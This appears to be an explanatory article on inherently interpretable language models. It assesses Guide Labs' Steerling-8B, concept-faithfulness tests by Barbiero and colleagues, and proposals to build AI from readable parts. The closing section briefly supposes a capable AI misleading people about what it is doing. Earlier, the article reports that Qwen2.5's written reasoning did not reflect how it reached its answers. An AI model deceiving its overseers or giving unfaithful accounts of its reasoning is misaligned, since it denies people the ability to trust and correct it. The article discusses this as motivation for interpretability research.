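The largest concept-based model that Barbiero and colleagues could find is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs. Before each prediction, it rewrites its internal state as a sum of concepts that people or programs labelled in advance, concepts it discovered during training, and a residual, according to Guide Labs' announcement of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The output is a linear function of this sum, so each concept's contribution can be calculated exactly.

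Guide Labs generated its roughly 33,000 labelled concepts automatically. A language model attached short tags to 44 million passages of text, and the company merged these 500 million or so tags into a single list. To check that the concepts meant something to people, the company showed nine annotators the words most typical of each of 100 concepts, without the label. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 55% of the annotators' responses rated the words as a recognisable concept, 27% rated them as borderline and 17% rated them as incoherent. In a later blind comparison on 34 concepts, annotators rated how well labels fitted the words. The automatic labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for labels written by other people.

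The automatic labels are at least as good as human ones, but a fair number of concepts may have little shared meaning for a label to describe. The study also tested words from the training text rather than the variables inside Steerling-8B, so it can't show whether the variable for "sports" also carries information about gender.

Barbiero and colleagues tested how far Steerling-8B's predictions depend on its labelled concepts. Their measure runs from 0, if every small change that affects the prediction also changes the concepts, to 1, if the two are unrelated. Keeping only the 500 or so most active concepts, 1.5% of the list, was enough to bring the score below 0.1. They ran a similar test on Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model that wrote out its reasoning before answering. It scored above 0.8, so its stated reasoning had little to do with how it produced its answers.

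That is a big difference in Steerling-8B's favour. But 500 concepts are far too many for someone to read for even a single token. When the researchers cut the number to 16, which a person could read, the model's predictions got worse. They also left the roughly 101,000 discovered concepts out of the calculation, so the result does not show how much those contribute.

Guide Labs' own claims are more optimistic. The company trained language models with and without the concept module across a thousandfold range of computing power, and reports that the module reduces performance by a small amount that does not grow with model size. It also reports that larger models detect concepts more accurately and route less of each prediction through the residual. If this holds up, it is good news for the approach, since many people expected the performance loss to grow. However, the result is for models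 that keep their discovered concepts and residual. In Barbiero and colleagues' experiment, a plain bottleneck without either reduced performance substantially.

The company also says that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of similar-sized open models on average, even though they used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and that it beats models with comparable training budgets. The table in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* only partly supports the second claim:

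| Model | Computing power relative to Steerling-8B | Average of all seven tests | Average without the two maths tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 76.9 |

Steerling-8B beats two of the three models in the lowest budget group, but LLaDA 8B scores ten points higher. Steerling-8B's lead over the two models it beats comes entirely from the maths tests, and Guide Labs gave it extra training on maths and code. On the remaining five tests it is slightly behind both (the last column is calculated from the company's figures). All of these models are small and far weaker than the strongest systems of 2026. Guide Labs calls Steerling-8B a first step and "not a fully transparent model".

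### Building AI from readable parts

Some people working on AI safety want to make the whole system readable, not just its last step. They worry that a capable system could mislead anyone who relies on its own account of what it is doing, or on another AI's translation. If the system reasoned in a form that people can read directly, such as a graph of named things and their relations, a plan to deceive someone would have to appear in the graph too.

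One proposal is to start with a small system that its designers fully understand, with a separate module for each function. Each time before enlarging it, they would have to predict what the new version will learn and how quickly. If they were wrong, they would go back to the theory instead of building something bigger. A more ambitious proposal is to train a symbolic world-model that describes how the world works in terms people can understand as well as they understand their own knowledge. People could then use it to answer scientific questions without having to trust an AI agent.

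These plans depend on the system learning concepts that people can recognise. Supporters hope that it will, because any capable learner has to simplify the same world and may divide it in similar ways. Moondream2 is weak evidence for this, since it had a usable representation of redness even though its answers were wrong. AlphaZero is some evidence against it, because researchers had to teach some of its concepts to grandmasters who had studied chess all their lives. If a system's concepts don't match ours, a graph of them would be about as hard to read as a formula whose variables have no known meaning.

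Another objection is that people can't fully explain their own thinking either. An experienced scientist can often tell which problems are worth working on but can't say how she knows. If a lot of expertise is like this, a system that has to express every step in named concepts may be much less capable, and developers would have a strong incentive to build systems without that constraint.
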